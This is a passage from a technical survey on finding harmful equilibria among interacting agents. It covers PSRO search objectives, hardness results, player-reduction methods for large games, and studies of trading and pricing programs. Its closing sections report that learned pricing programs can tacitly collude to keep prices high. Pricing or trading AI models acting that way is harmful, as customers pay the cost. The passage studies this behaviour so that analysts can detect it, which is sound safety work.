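|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Social equity | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |
| Social welfare | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Nash product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

The standard search found equilibria with total payoffs a third lower than those of the best ones in the table. The social welfare objective raised the total but left player 2 worse off than the standard search did, so an analyst who counts harm to each player separately would judge that result differently from one who looks only at the total. The objective worked best with α = 0.8 and did less well with equal weights, even though equal weights reproduce the sum of the payoffs.

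In the other setting, which is closer to a search for harm, an attacker tries to break into a network of 100 nodes and can attack several at once, while a defender chooses which nodes to protect. The game is too large to analyse in full, so Wang and Wellman trained 125 varied strategies and then searched among them. At the equilibria from the standard search, the defender averaged −56.67 and the attacker 27.50. With the objective that minimises the opponent's payoff, the figures were −84.91 and 84.98. An analyst who had only the standard result would have underestimated the defender's possible loss by a third. The result covers one network and one set of strategies, but it shows that changing the training objective can lead the same loop to a much worse equilibrium.

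*Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) steers the search more gently. Each round, the method builds a policy that imitates the behaviour behind high total payoffs in past runs. A second policy then trains for its own payoff against the current solution, with a penalty for straying far from the imitator. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, the method tended to find equilibria with higher total payoffs than ordinary PSRO did, and it needed no extra simulation. To search for harm instead, an analyst could imitate the runs with the highest harm scores. This only works if some past run was harmful, so it would not help a search that has only ever priced Low.

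Arumugam and colleagues train a language model with a reward that subtracts penalties for exploitability, collusion and outside harm. The same reversal of sign turns these penalties into bonuses for a harm search. Their method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above average. They report that a penalty with the same value for every attempt cancels out of this comparison, so the model learns nothing from it. A harm bonus must therefore also differ between attempts.

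### Rechecking with selfish deviations

A policy trained to cause harm belongs on the list of possible strategies, but it isn't evidence of how a deployed agent would behave, because that agent will pursue its own payoff. Any profile the steered search returns must therefore pass a test against purely self-interested deviations, with λ set to zero.

Suppose the shops could also charge a Medium price, which earns 5 against High and causes a harm of 4. With λ = 2, a policy trained against High scores 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 for pricing High and 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 for pricing Medium. Training returns High, which is already on the list, so the search reports High/High as stable. But a profit-seeking agent would gain 1 by switching to Medium, so High/High is not an equilibrium of this larger game. The analyst should add Medium and solve the table again, because Medium/Medium may also be a harmful equilibrium.

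A policy that maximizes an agent's own payoff plus λ times harm can fall short of the agent's best possible payoff by as much as λ times the range of the harm scores. In the two-price game, with λ just above 1, this limit is about 6, which is more than any payoff in the table. Gradually reducing λ to zero during training closes the gap if training succeeds.

Wang and Wellman give a similar example, the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name 5, each earns 6. A player who names 4 instead earns 7 and leaves the other with 3. Players have the same incentive to go slightly lower at every number above 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 1 and earn 2 each. When each new policy maximises the other player's payoff, and the solver uses a matching notion of equilibrium, the search stops with both players naming 5. Either player could gain 1 by switching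 to 4, so this profile has a regret of 1 and is not a Nash equilibrium, though it may interest an analyst as an outcome that agents could drift into.

Wang and Wellman ran the selfish test on the bargaining game by training new policies, with a standard reinforcement learning method, to exploit the equilibria from the Nash product and social welfare searches. They found regrets of around 0.01, while average payoffs were between 3 and 10. An accurately measured profitable deviation shows that a profile is not an equilibrium, but weak training can miss one, so it makes sense to use the strongest training on the most harmful candidates.

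### Why no method is fast on every game

Finding the worst Nash equilibrium can be hard even when the analyst has listed every strategy and knows the exact payoffs. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which the players earn at least a given amount. Conitzer and Sandholm extended this in 2008 to many other properties and to symmetric games. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. Gilboa and Zemel's result also applies to finding harmful equilibria when the analyst defines harm as the players' total profit, which customers pay.

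Finding the worst equilibrium is manageable for small tables. With two players and ten policies each, a program can check every pair of subsets of policies that the two mixtures might use. There are about a million such pairs, but the number grows to about 10^24 with 40 policies each.

Correlated equilibria avoid the problem only while the analyst can write out the whole payoff table. With many players, researchers describe games more compactly, for example by listing which players affect one another. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 that finding some correlated equilibrium is fast in many such games, but finding the best one is NP-hard in general. They also found exceptions, including games in which only the number of players choosing each strategy matters.

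*Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that in compactly described games, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is even slightly above the lowest such an equilibrium can have. If harm is measured by the players' total profit, no fast search is guaranteed to find an equilibrium more harmful than the mildest one. Simple learning rules reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria quickly, but with no guarantee about which ones. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding approximate correlated equilibria in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on its own action and a summary of everyone's actions, such as the average price.

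*Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* gives a polynomial-time method for finding the best coarse correlated equilibrium in games that unfold over several moves, if there are two players and no chance events. With chance events or more than two players, the problem is NP-hard.

An analyst might settle for an approximate equilibrium that is nearly the worst. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2015) studies the corresponding problem of finding one that is nearly the best. It proves that for two players with N strategies each, this takes about N^(log N) steps, more than any polynomial, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows as 2^(cn) for some c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT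 is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of short logical conditions.

ETH is false. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a 3-SAT algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. The bound of Braverman and colleagues has therefore lost its support. They had turned a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game with about 2^√n strategies, so a much faster search for near-best equilibria would have solved 3-SAT faster than ETH allowed.

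The bound may still be true. Braverman and colleagues cite earlier work showing, without ETH, that the problem is at least as hard as finding a small hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. A weaker assumption about 3-SAT could also restore part of the bound. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch proposes the assumption that, for some c below 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. With c = 0.9, the same translation into games would still require about N^((log N)^0.8) steps. With c at 1/2 or below, it would give only a polynomial bound.

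Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gives a more secure hardness result. The paper proves that finding any approximate equilibrium, good or bad, takes nearly N^(log N) steps when the permitted regret is small enough. A nearly worst approximate equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard. The proof assumes a separate hypothesis, ETH for PPAD, about a class of problems that, like finding a Nash equilibrium, always have a solution. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict this hypothesis, because it already allows for savings of that size.

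Under the same hypothesis, Deng and colleagues extend the bound to any permitted regret smaller than the full range of payoffs, provided the game has enough players. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the time also rises steeply as the permitted regret ε shrinks, to nearly N^(log N/ε²). This proof relies on a second conjecture about the same class of problems, and Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of that conjecture.

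The refutation of ETH makes no practical difference to a search for harmful equilibria. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer. The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH. All of these results describe the hardest games of a given size. They rule out a method that is fast on every game, but a particular market may be much easier to solve.

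### When a search finds nothing

An analyst who has used all these methods and found no harmful equilibrium can conclude that none exists only if several premises are true.

**The argument assumes that the solver examined every equilibrium in the table.** A solver that returns one equilibrium per run does not meet this premise. If the table is small enough to write out, the linear program covers all correlated equilibria in one step, and these include every Nash equilibrium. If the worst harm it finds is below the limit, the premise holds.

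**The payoffs and harm scores are accurate.** Enough simulation runs, together with the tolerances described above, ensure this to a stated level of confidence. This guarantee covers the simulator but not the market it imitates.

An analyst is right to dismiss a candidate equilibrium if deviating from it raises an agent's own payoff by clearly more than the sampling error. A gain of 0.02 with a sampling error of 0.05 does not justify dismissing it.

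**The list contains the strategies that a harmful equilibrium needs.** The PSRO run that stopped at Low/Low met every other premise. Its table had one entry with exact payoffs, its solver examined the only profile, and it dismissed nothing. The conclusion was still false because the list didn't include High.

Neither the table nor the measure of progress that Wang and colleagues recommend, the smallest regret of any profile built from the list, can reveal such a gap. The list with only Low on it gets a perfect score because Low/Low is an equilibrium of the full game. The measure was designed for finding a solution, so a list that yields only a harmless one can still score perfectly.

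Finding the worst equilibrium is harder when an analyst has only a fixed set of records, such as market logs. Nguyen and Wellman observe in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the records may cover only a small part of the game, so it is generally infeasible even to verify a proposed equilibrium, let alone rule out others.

A clean result therefore supports only the claim that, in this simulator and at the stated confidence, no equilibrium built from the listed policies exceeds the harm limit, and that a stated number of further searches, with given starting policies and values of λ, added no policy that changed this. The claim has some force if this kind of search usually finds harm where it exists.

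An analyst can estimate how often the search finds harmful equilibria by planting known ones in copies of the simulator and counting how many it recovers. Suppose that before the search the analyst puts the chance of a harmful equilibrium at 30%, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If it recovers 90% of such equilibria, finding none lowers the chance to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. If it recovers only 20%, finding none lowers the chance only to 0.24/0.94, or about 26%. The planted equilibria also have to be the kind the analyst is looking for. A search that recovers every planted bad convention may still miss a cartel that depends on punishing price cuts.

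## How the cost grows with the number of agents

The examples so far have had only a few players, but a market or an online platform may have hundreds of agents. If n agents each choose among |S| strategies, there are |S|^n possible profiles, because any choice by one agent can occur with any choices by the others. With five strategies each, ten agents can form 5^10 = 9,765,625 profiles, and 101 agents can form about 4 × 10^70.

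There are far fewer profiles when the agents are interchangeable, because only the number of agents using each strategy matters. In *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012) count them by drawing each profile as a row of dots and bars, where each dot is an agent and the bars separate the strategies. With six agents and four strategies, the row `...|..||.` means that three agents use the first strategy, two use the second, none use the third and one uses the fourth. With n agents and |S| strategies, a row has n dots and |S| − 1 bars, so the number of profiles is the number of ways to choose which n of the n + |S| − 1 symbols are dots, written C(n + |S| − 1, n).

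Adding a strategy adds every profile in which at least one agent uses it. With one agent fixed on the new strategy, the other n − 1 can each use any of the |S| + 1 strategies, which gives C(n + |S| − 1, n − 1) new profiles. The table starts from five strategies.

| Agents | Profiles if agents differ | Profiles if interchangeable | Added by a sixth strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 35 | 21 |
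| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 2,002 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 10,626 | 42,504 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^34 | 316,251 | 3,162,510 |
| 101 | 3.9 × 10^70 | 4,780,230 | 96,560,646 |

PSRO adds strategies round by round, so the last column shows how many new profiles the next round would need to keep the payoff table complete. With 101 agents, the sixth strategy needs 20 times as many new profiles as the first five needed together. Researchers had already met this limit in a 2002 study, described by Wiedenbeck and Wellman, of a market with 20 traders and three strategies. The study had 231 profiles, and a fourth strategy would have added 1,540.

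Agents are often interchangeable only within roles, such as buyers and sellers. The total number of profiles is then the product of the numbers for each role. If there are ten buyers and ten sellers, and each agent chooses among three strategies, there are 66 × 66 = 4,356 profiles.

Checking whether one profile is an equilibrium takes far fewer payoff estimates than filling the whole payoff table. *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Cassell, 2014) gives an example in which 100 agents have three strategies each and all use the first. Each agent has two ways to deviate, so the check takes 201 profiles out of 5 × 10^47, or three if the agents are interchangeable. But Cassell adds that finding every equilibrium requires a payoff estimate for every pure profile, since any profile left out might be an equilibrium. A search for harmful equilibria needs high recall, so it requires the full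 table.

### Four costs

The number of profiles is one of four factors that determine how much work the analysis takes. Another is the number of runs per profile, which grows slowly. With the payoff range and target error from the earlier two-price game, Hoeffding's formula gives about 16,500 runs per profile for 101 agents and five strategies, up from 4,060.

Each run also takes more computation as the number of agents grows. A run with 101 agents needs at least 101 decisions per step, and if every agent reads messages from every other, the work grows with the number of pairs, which is 5,050 for 101 agents.

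Finally, training takes more computation as the number of agents grows. Training one response for a million steps against 100 opponents takes 101 million decisions, only a million of them by the policy being trained. Each round would need 101 training runs if the agents all differed, but interchangeable agents need only one because they can all use the same new policy.

The first three costs multiply. *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from preparing an agent for an eight-player travel-booking tournament. There were 35 candidate strategies, and a reliable estimate for each profile took about two hours (about 12 runs of ten minutes each). Estimating every profile would have taken 4.5 trillion hours. Treating the players as interchangeable reduced this to 236 million hours, or about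 27,000 years.

Language-model agents make each run more expensive. Sun and Li (2025) point out in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* that a traffic simulation with one such agent per traveller must call the model at least once per traveller on every simulated day. The price depends on the model and on how much text each agent reads and writes. As an illustration, if each agent cost one cent per run, 1,000 runs of each of the 4,780,230 profiles would cost about $4.8 billion. Having the model write a strategy once as a program avoids most of this cost, because the program can then be rerun without the model.

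### How many profiles any search must see

A well-designed search may not need the whole payoff table. Theorists study the limits of such searches with the query model, in which an algorithm submits a strategy profile and a black box returns every player's payoff. Only the number of queries counts, and computation between them is unlimited.

Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan proved that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries in the number of players, even to find an approximate correlated equilibrium. Randomized algorithms need only polynomially many, which left open whether they could also find a Nash equilibrium with that few queries. In *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), Babichenko proved that they cannot always do so, even when each player has only two actions. The proof covers well-supported approximate equilibria, in which every action a player uses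 must have a payoff within ε of the player's best response. Rubinstein extended the exponential bound to ordinary approximate equilibria. According to *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021), Rubinstein's bound holds even if a constant fraction of the players may have a larger regret.

These results do not depend on any unproved hypothesis. They concern the number of questions, not computing time, so they would hold even if ETH were false or P equaled NP.

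The theorems also provide little information about any particular market. Babichenko proves a lower bound of 2^(n/22170) queries for n-player games with two actions per player, which is barely more than one query for 101 players. A version for games with 3,609 actions per player gives a bound of about 16 × 2^(n/6) / n^4, which is less than one query for 101 players but about two million for 300. The theorems establish that the number of queries must eventually become enormous in the hardest games, but not how many players that takes.

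The bounds also apply to the agents themselves. Babichenko shows that for a wide class of adaptive rules, play can take exponentially long to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves a similar lower bound on how much information the players must exchange, even when the approximation allows a small fraction of them to play badly. Large groups of learning agents may therefore spend a long time away from any Nash equilibrium.

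The bounds do not apply to approximate correlated equilibria if the algorithm may randomise. In each round, the algorithm can compare every player's action with the alternatives and shift the player towards the actions that would have earned more. With 101 players and five strategies, a round takes at most 405 queries. After enough rounds, the record of joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium.

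Some other kinds of game also need fewer queries. If the players are interchangeable and the number of strategies is fixed, even the full table grows only polynomially with n. Babichenko cites a result by Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth that relatively few queries are enough for any game with a short description, though their algorithm may take a very long time to run. Fewer queries can also be enough when no single player has much effect on the others' payoffs. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* reports that when each player has two actions and can change another's payoff by at most 1/n, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough to find an equilibrium with a regret of at most 1/8, which is a loose tolerance if payoffs range from 0 to 1.

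All these exceptions concern finding some equilibrium. Finding the most harmful one can take exponentially many queries, whichever equilibrium notion the analyst uses. For example, consider a game in which each of 101 agents earns 1 from Low and 0 from High, whatever the others do. The only exception is one secret profile, with at least two agents on High, where everyone earns 2 and outsiders suffer great harm. All-Low is an equilibrium, and 102 queries confirm it. The secret profile is also an equilibrium, because an agent that leaves it earns at most 1. But the payoffs in other profiles don't help locate it, so a search has to try profiles one by one, out of 2^101 (about 2.5 × 10^30), until it finds the secret one. If the agents were interchangeable, there would be only 102 profiles to try.

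### Letting one player stand for many

The number of competitors affects how agents behave, so an analyst can't simply simulate five agents instead of 101. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid and each bidder's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is half of the bidder's value with two bidders and three quarters with four.

Player reduction keeps all the agents in the simulation but reduces the number of independent choices. In hierarchical reduction, which Wellman and colleagues introduced in 2005, each player in the reduced game chooses one strategy for a group of agents. When they reduced the four-bidder auction to two players, the equilibrium was to bid two thirds of one's value. In the full four-bidder auction, bidding two thirds has almost ten times less regret than bidding according to the equilibrium of the two-bidder auction.

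Hierarchical reduction can hide a harmful equilibrium because a deviation in the reduced game moves a whole group. In the earlier example, ten fishing fleets all fish heavily because doing so earns a fleet an extra 3 and lowers every fleet's payoff, including its own, by only 1. Suppose the game is reduced to two players with five fleets each. If a player switches its five fleets to heavy fishing, each of them gains 3 but loses 5. The only equilibrium of the reduced game is therefore for everyone to hold back, so the analysis misses the harmful equilibrium of the real game.

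A reduced game can also miss harmful conventions. Suppose each of ten agents earns 1 for every other agent that shares its message format if the format is insecure, and 3 if it is safer. When all ten use the insecure format, each earns 9, and an agent that switches alone earns 0, so the convention is an equilibrium. But if five agents switch together, each earns 12, so the convention is not an equilibrium in a reduced game where agents switch in groups of five.

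Twins reduction avoids this problem. The reduced game has two players, each of which controls one agent and treats the other player as representing all the other agents. A deviation again changes only one agent's strategy, so the method gives the right answer in both examples. But every profile it simulates has at most two strategies, so it cannot show how three or more interact.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction combines the two ideas. Each player controls one agent and treats each of the other players as a group. If 101 agents become five players, each of the other four players stands for 25 agents. Take a reduced profile in which two players use strategy A, one uses B and two use C. The payoff of each strategy comes from a different simulation:

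| Payoff needed | Agents using A | Agents using B | Agents using C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 25 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 26 |

In the first row, one agent uses A and represents only itself, while each of the other four players represents 25 agents. With five strategies available, those four players can choose C(8, 4) = 70 combinations of strategies. Pairing each combination with the remaining agent's five choices gives at most 350 profiles. The next table assumes 1,000 runs per profile and counts each agent in each run as one agent-run.

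| Method, for 101 agents and five strategies | Profiles | Agent-runs | Who moves in a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 4,780,230 | 483 billion | One agent |
| Hierarchical, five players | 126 | 13 million | About 20 agents |
| Twins | 25 | 2.5 million | One agent |
| Deviation-preserving, five players | 350 | 35 million | One agent |

At the illustrative price of one cent per agent-run, deviation-preserving reduction would cost about $350,000 instead of $4.8 billion. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also describe a variant that runs fewer simulations by reusing one when two profiles differ by only one agent. By their formula, it would need 245 profiles here.

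Deviation-preserving reduction keeps every equilibrium in which all agents use the same pure strategy, and adds no false ones of that kind. It only approximates mixed equilibria, and it can miss equilibria in which agents use different pure strategies. It also leaves much of the table empty. With two strategies, A and B, it simulates only the cases where 0, 1, 25, 26, 50, 51, 75, 76, 100 or 101 agents use A, so it will miss a crash that happens only when between 10 and 20 agents do.

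Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the methods on hundreds of random games with 12 or 100 agents. For any size of hierarchical reduction, there was a deviation-preserving reduction that used fewer profiles and gave equilibria with lower regret. Deviation-preserving reduction was less reliable at identifying which strategies agents would use than at finding equilibria with low regret. In congestion games with 12 agents and six strategies, the equilibria of the four-player reduction differed from those of the full game by 0.1 strategies on average. In games where agents decide how much credit to extend to one another, they differed by 1.6, compared with 3.7 for hierarchical reduction.

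These tests compared one equilibrium per game, found from an even starting mixture, so they measure accuracy but not recall. Wellman and colleagues (2005) provide a little evidence on recall. They computed complete lists of equilibria for 15 random games with six players and two strategies. Hierarchical reduction to three players preserved every equilibrium in 11 games and a close match for each in two more. In the last two, the reduced games had fewer equilibria than the full games. They also warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad.

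### Markets with hundreds of traders

The largest applications of player reduction are to simulated financial markets. Brinkman (2018), in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, studied markets of up to 216 traders with 13 strategies, reduced them to six players and ran each simulated profile 10,000 times. The complete reduced table would have had about 80,000 profiles, so Brinkman solved games with one or a few strategies, tested deviations to the rest, and added the best response when a deviation raised a trader's payoff. With three strategies, a complete reduced table has 63 profiles, and simulating them 10,000 times each with 216 traders takes 136 million agent-runs. In later chapters, Brinkman reduces 238 traders to four players and, in another market, 66 ordinary traders to six players and 486 trend followers to two.

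Brinkman then tested each equilibrium in the full-size market by drawing every trader's strategy from the equilibrium mixture and measuring regret, which is how much a single trader could gain by deviating. With 216 traders, the upper confidence limits on regret ranged from about 7 to 44. These limits are small compared with the standard deviation of traders' private values for a unit, which was about 2,200, so the reduction had produced good approximate equilibria.

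A check like this takes little compute. For 101 agents and five strategies, running each possible deviation 1,000 times takes about half a million agent-runs. The check catches false equilibria but cannot recover ones the search missed. In a market with only four buyers and four sellers, which needed no reduction, Brinkman's search missed two equilibria that earlier researchers had reported. The missed equilibria had higher regret limits than the ones it found, so they may be less plausible, but Brinkman says the method is not guaranteed to find every equilibrium.

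### Filling in payoffs without simulating them

Another approach is to simulate some profiles and predict the payoffs of the rest, either by averaging neighbouring profiles or with a neural network. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) train a network that takes a mixed strategy used by everyone and predicts the payoff one agent would get from each pure strategy against it. An equilibrium search needs exactly these payoffs, and the network can learn them from a tiny fraction of a game's possible outcomes.

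According to the abstract of *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, the method then runs new simulations near each candidate equilibrium and retrains the network. This uses simulations efficiently when the aim is to find one accurate equilibrium, but it can miss harmful ones. If the network wrongly predicts a profitable deviation from a harmful equilibrium, the method will not propose that equilibrium as a candidate, and no new simulation will correct the error. A network also tends to smooth over sudden changes. In the game with the secret profile, nothing in the data from the other profiles would lead a network to predict anything unusual there. Some simulations should therefore go to profiles chosen at random, or to profiles where several trained networks disagree.

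A learned model can also cover a family of games. Wellman and colleagues describe work by Madelyn Gatchel and Bryce Wiedenbeck in which the number of players can be one of the model's inputs. An analyst could use such a model to look for the size at which a harmless equilibrium becomes harmful, but would need to confirm the answer with full-size simulations.

Graphical games need fewer simulations when each agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of a few neighbours. If 101 agents have five strategies and three neighbours each, an agent's payoff depends on four choices, which gives 5^4 = 625 payoffs per agent and 63,125 for the whole game, even if every agent is different. This saving holds only if the graph is correct. A price that all the agents watch connects every agent to every other, and a private channel unknown to the analyst can do the same.

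Large tables are also slow to solve. To compute what one agent earns from a strategy when the other 100 follow a mixture of five, a program has to account for about 4.6 million combinations, and an equilibrium search repeats this calculation many times. In 2023 Wiedenbeck and Brinkman published data structures that make it much faster without losing detail, but they require payoffs that have already been simulated or predicted.

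### Treating the others as a crowd

A mean-field game goes further than player reduction by assuming so many interchangeable agents that no single one affects the population as a whole. An agent's payoff depends on its own strategy and the share of the population using each strategy. The number of agents is no longer part of the problem, so analysing a million agents takes the same amount of computation as analysing a thousand.

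Ordinary PSRO can't use this model without a change. If each of the two identical roads from the earlier example has a delay equal to the fourth power of its share of drivers, a table of pure profiles records a delay of 1 on the first road when everyone uses it and 0 when nobody does. Averaging these entries for an even split gives 0.5, but the true delay is (1/2)^4, or about 0.06. The solver therefore has to query the simulator at candidate mixtures, because a finite table of pure profiles doesn't determine their payoffs. Muller and colleagues adapted PSRO to mean-field games in 2022, and Wang and Wellman developed a similar approach in 2023. Both methods keep PSRO's outer loop.

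The mean-field model leaves out the random variation of a finite group. If 101 agents each choose between two roads by tossing a coin, the share on the first road has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, while in the mean-field game it is always exactly half. The model also leaves out any equilibrium that depends on noticing what one agent does. A cartel that punishes price cuts works only if its members can detect a single shop undercutting them. If they see only the population's average price, which one shop cannot move, they never punish the cut, so any shop gains by cutting its price. A mean-field analysis would therefore report that the cartel cannot last. Deviation-preserving reduction would record the punishment, because it would still simulate 100 shops that follow the cartel's rule and one that undercuts them.

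Sun and Li use a related shortcut for language-model agents. One agent represents each group of similar travellers and keeps a mixed strategy for the group. The language model judges which routes worked well, and a fixed rule adjusts that strategy in steps that shrink over time. On three test networks, traffic approached the standard traffic equilibrium, in which no traveller could switch to a faster route. When the language model adjusted the strategy itself, traffic kept fluctuating. A stable simulation is useful for road planning, but if deployed agents will adjust their own strategies, the fluctuation may be the harm that a safety analyst needs to find.

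### What the shortcuts hide

Reduced games can easily miss small coalitions. Suppose four of 101 sellers secretly coordinate their prices. With five reduced players, hierarchical reduction moves about 20 sellers at once and deviation-preserving reduction moves one, so neither tests a joint deviation by four. The analyst can add the coalition as an extra player that chooses one strategy for all four members, and reduce the other 97 sellers to five players as before. With five strategies, this takes up to 2,380 profiles, compared with 350 without the coalition. If the four members can each choose a different strategy, it takes up to 33,320. Because the sellers are interchangeable, the analyst can pick any four, but each coalition size needs its own analysis.

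A few influential agents cause a different problem because they are not interchangeable with the rest. Brinkman notes that deviation-preserving reduction typically works well when no other single agent has much effect on an agent's payoff. A dominant trading firm breaks that condition, as does a provider whose one decision changes thousands of agents. Giving the influential agent its own role distinguishes it from the rest and takes about as much work as adding a coalition that acts as a single agent. It is hard to know beforehand which agents are influential, particularly if an agent becomes influential only in a crisis.

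An agent's position in a network can matter even when all the agents run the same program. Suppose one agent is a hub connected to 100 others, which are connected only to the hub, and a compromised agent does one unit of harm to each agent it is connected to. The harm is 100 if the hub is compromised and 1 if any other agent is. A table that records only the number of compromised agents has a single entry for both cases, and if each agent is equally likely to be compromised, the average harm for that entry is about 2. This average is below a harm limit of 10, although the worst case is ten times the limit. Recording the largest harm as well as the average would reveal the problem, provided the hub was compromised in at least one run.

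Even a simulation that includes every agent can miss rare mixtures of types. Suppose each of 101 traders has a 5% chance of being a type that sells in a panic, and the market collapses if 15 or more are of that type. On average, a run has about five such traders, and about 0.015% of runs have 15 or more. A thousand runs of a profile therefore have about a 14% chance of including at least one collapse. A model with one representative trader, who always panics at the average rate, would never produce a collapse. But if the market opened a million times with a new set of traders each time, it would collapse about 150 times. An analyst who suspects such a threshold can simulate markets with 15 or more panicking traders directly, then weight the harm by the probability of that mixture.

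## What such analyses have found among pricing programs and language models

Researchers have looked for harmful outcomes among interacting programs either by building a payoff table and searching it for equilibria, or by letting the agents interact and recording what happens. Watching the agents requires fewer resources and no list of strategies, but it doesn't show whether any agent would gain by behaving differently, and so whether the outcome would last.

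### Trading programs

In the 2003 supply-chain tournament, six trading agents bought parts, assembled PCs and sold them over a simulated year. Suppliers charged less when they had more spare capacity, so parts were cheapest on the first day, at half their list price. Each agent therefore benefited from ordering most of its parts that day. When many did so, they committed to a year's supply before anyone knew how many PCs customers would want, and if demand was low, they had to cut prices to clear their stock.

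Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, modelled first-day ordering as a game with two strategies, ordering heavily or treating the day like any other. They simulated each combination of strategies at least 30 times and adjusted the profits for differences in demand. Each additional agent that ordered heavily reduced the agents' total profit by $20.9 million. Even so, four of the six agents ordered heavily in the only pure equilibrium. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent did so with probability 0.82 and lost $9.59 million on average.

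The University of Michigan team that ran the analysis had already foreseen this harm from the rules, so the search explained it but did not discover it. Rival entrants began ordering heavily in the qualifying rounds. During the tournament, the team's agent blocked the others by asking every supplier for 85,000 units of each part, or 170 days' capacity. In the simulated game, adding one blocking agent turned the average loss into a profit of $5.92 million or $7.01 million, depending on the equilibrium.

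The contest's designers made several changes to the rules to discourage unwanted buying, but agents kept doing it. In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) estimated how the outcome depended on one key setting, the charge for storing parts. They concluded that no reasonable charge would have been likely to solve the problem.

In 2021 Xintong Wang and colleagues applied the method to spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel to mislead others about demand. They searched for equilibria among simulated traders that could either learn from the list of open orders or ignore it. Traders that learned from the list made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade, but when an equilibrium included them, a spoofer could distort prices and reduce those gains. The researchers wrote the spoofer's strategy, so the study measured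 the damage from a known manipulation.

### Pricing programs that choose how to compete

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two pricing programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, question how far this result applies to real markets. The programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn this, which would take 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes. When trained programs faced unfamiliar opponents, collusion faded and took roughly 40,000 rounds, or more than a year, to return. Most such experiments also gave both programs the same settings, although real rivals choose their own.

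Luo and colleagues therefore let each seller choose its program. They asked whether a seller that picks the most profitable program, given its rival's choice, would end up with one that colludes. In their main tests, they measured profits after 10,000 rounds, or about three months.

The market has two sellers. Each round, they each choose one of 15 prices, knowing both prices from the previous round. The prices run from just below the competitive price, which is the one-round equilibrium, to the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. A lower price attracts more customers but not all of them, because the products differ and some people buy neither.

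To measure the outcome, Luo and colleagues use the collusion index, following Calvano and colleagues:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0% means full competition and 100% means full collusion. In the version of the two-price game where undercutting earns 5, the competitive profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 4. If one shop prices Low and the other High, they earn 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 and an index of 25%. An index of 70% would mean an average profit of 3.4. The index measures only the sellers' profits, so it may not match the harm to customers. In the two-price example, customers suffer a third of the maximum harm when the index is 25%.

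### Sorting policies into categories

The two prices from the previous round can form 15 × 15 = 225 situations, so there are 15^225, or about 4 × 10^264, fixed rules for choosing the next price. No table can hold them all. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs, which gave them 1,000 policies, and rated each policy in two ways. Paired cooperativeness is how well it does with its training partner. Cooperative robustness is how well it does against an opponent that knows the policy and plays a best response to it. They then picked out three categories:

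| Category | With its training partner | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
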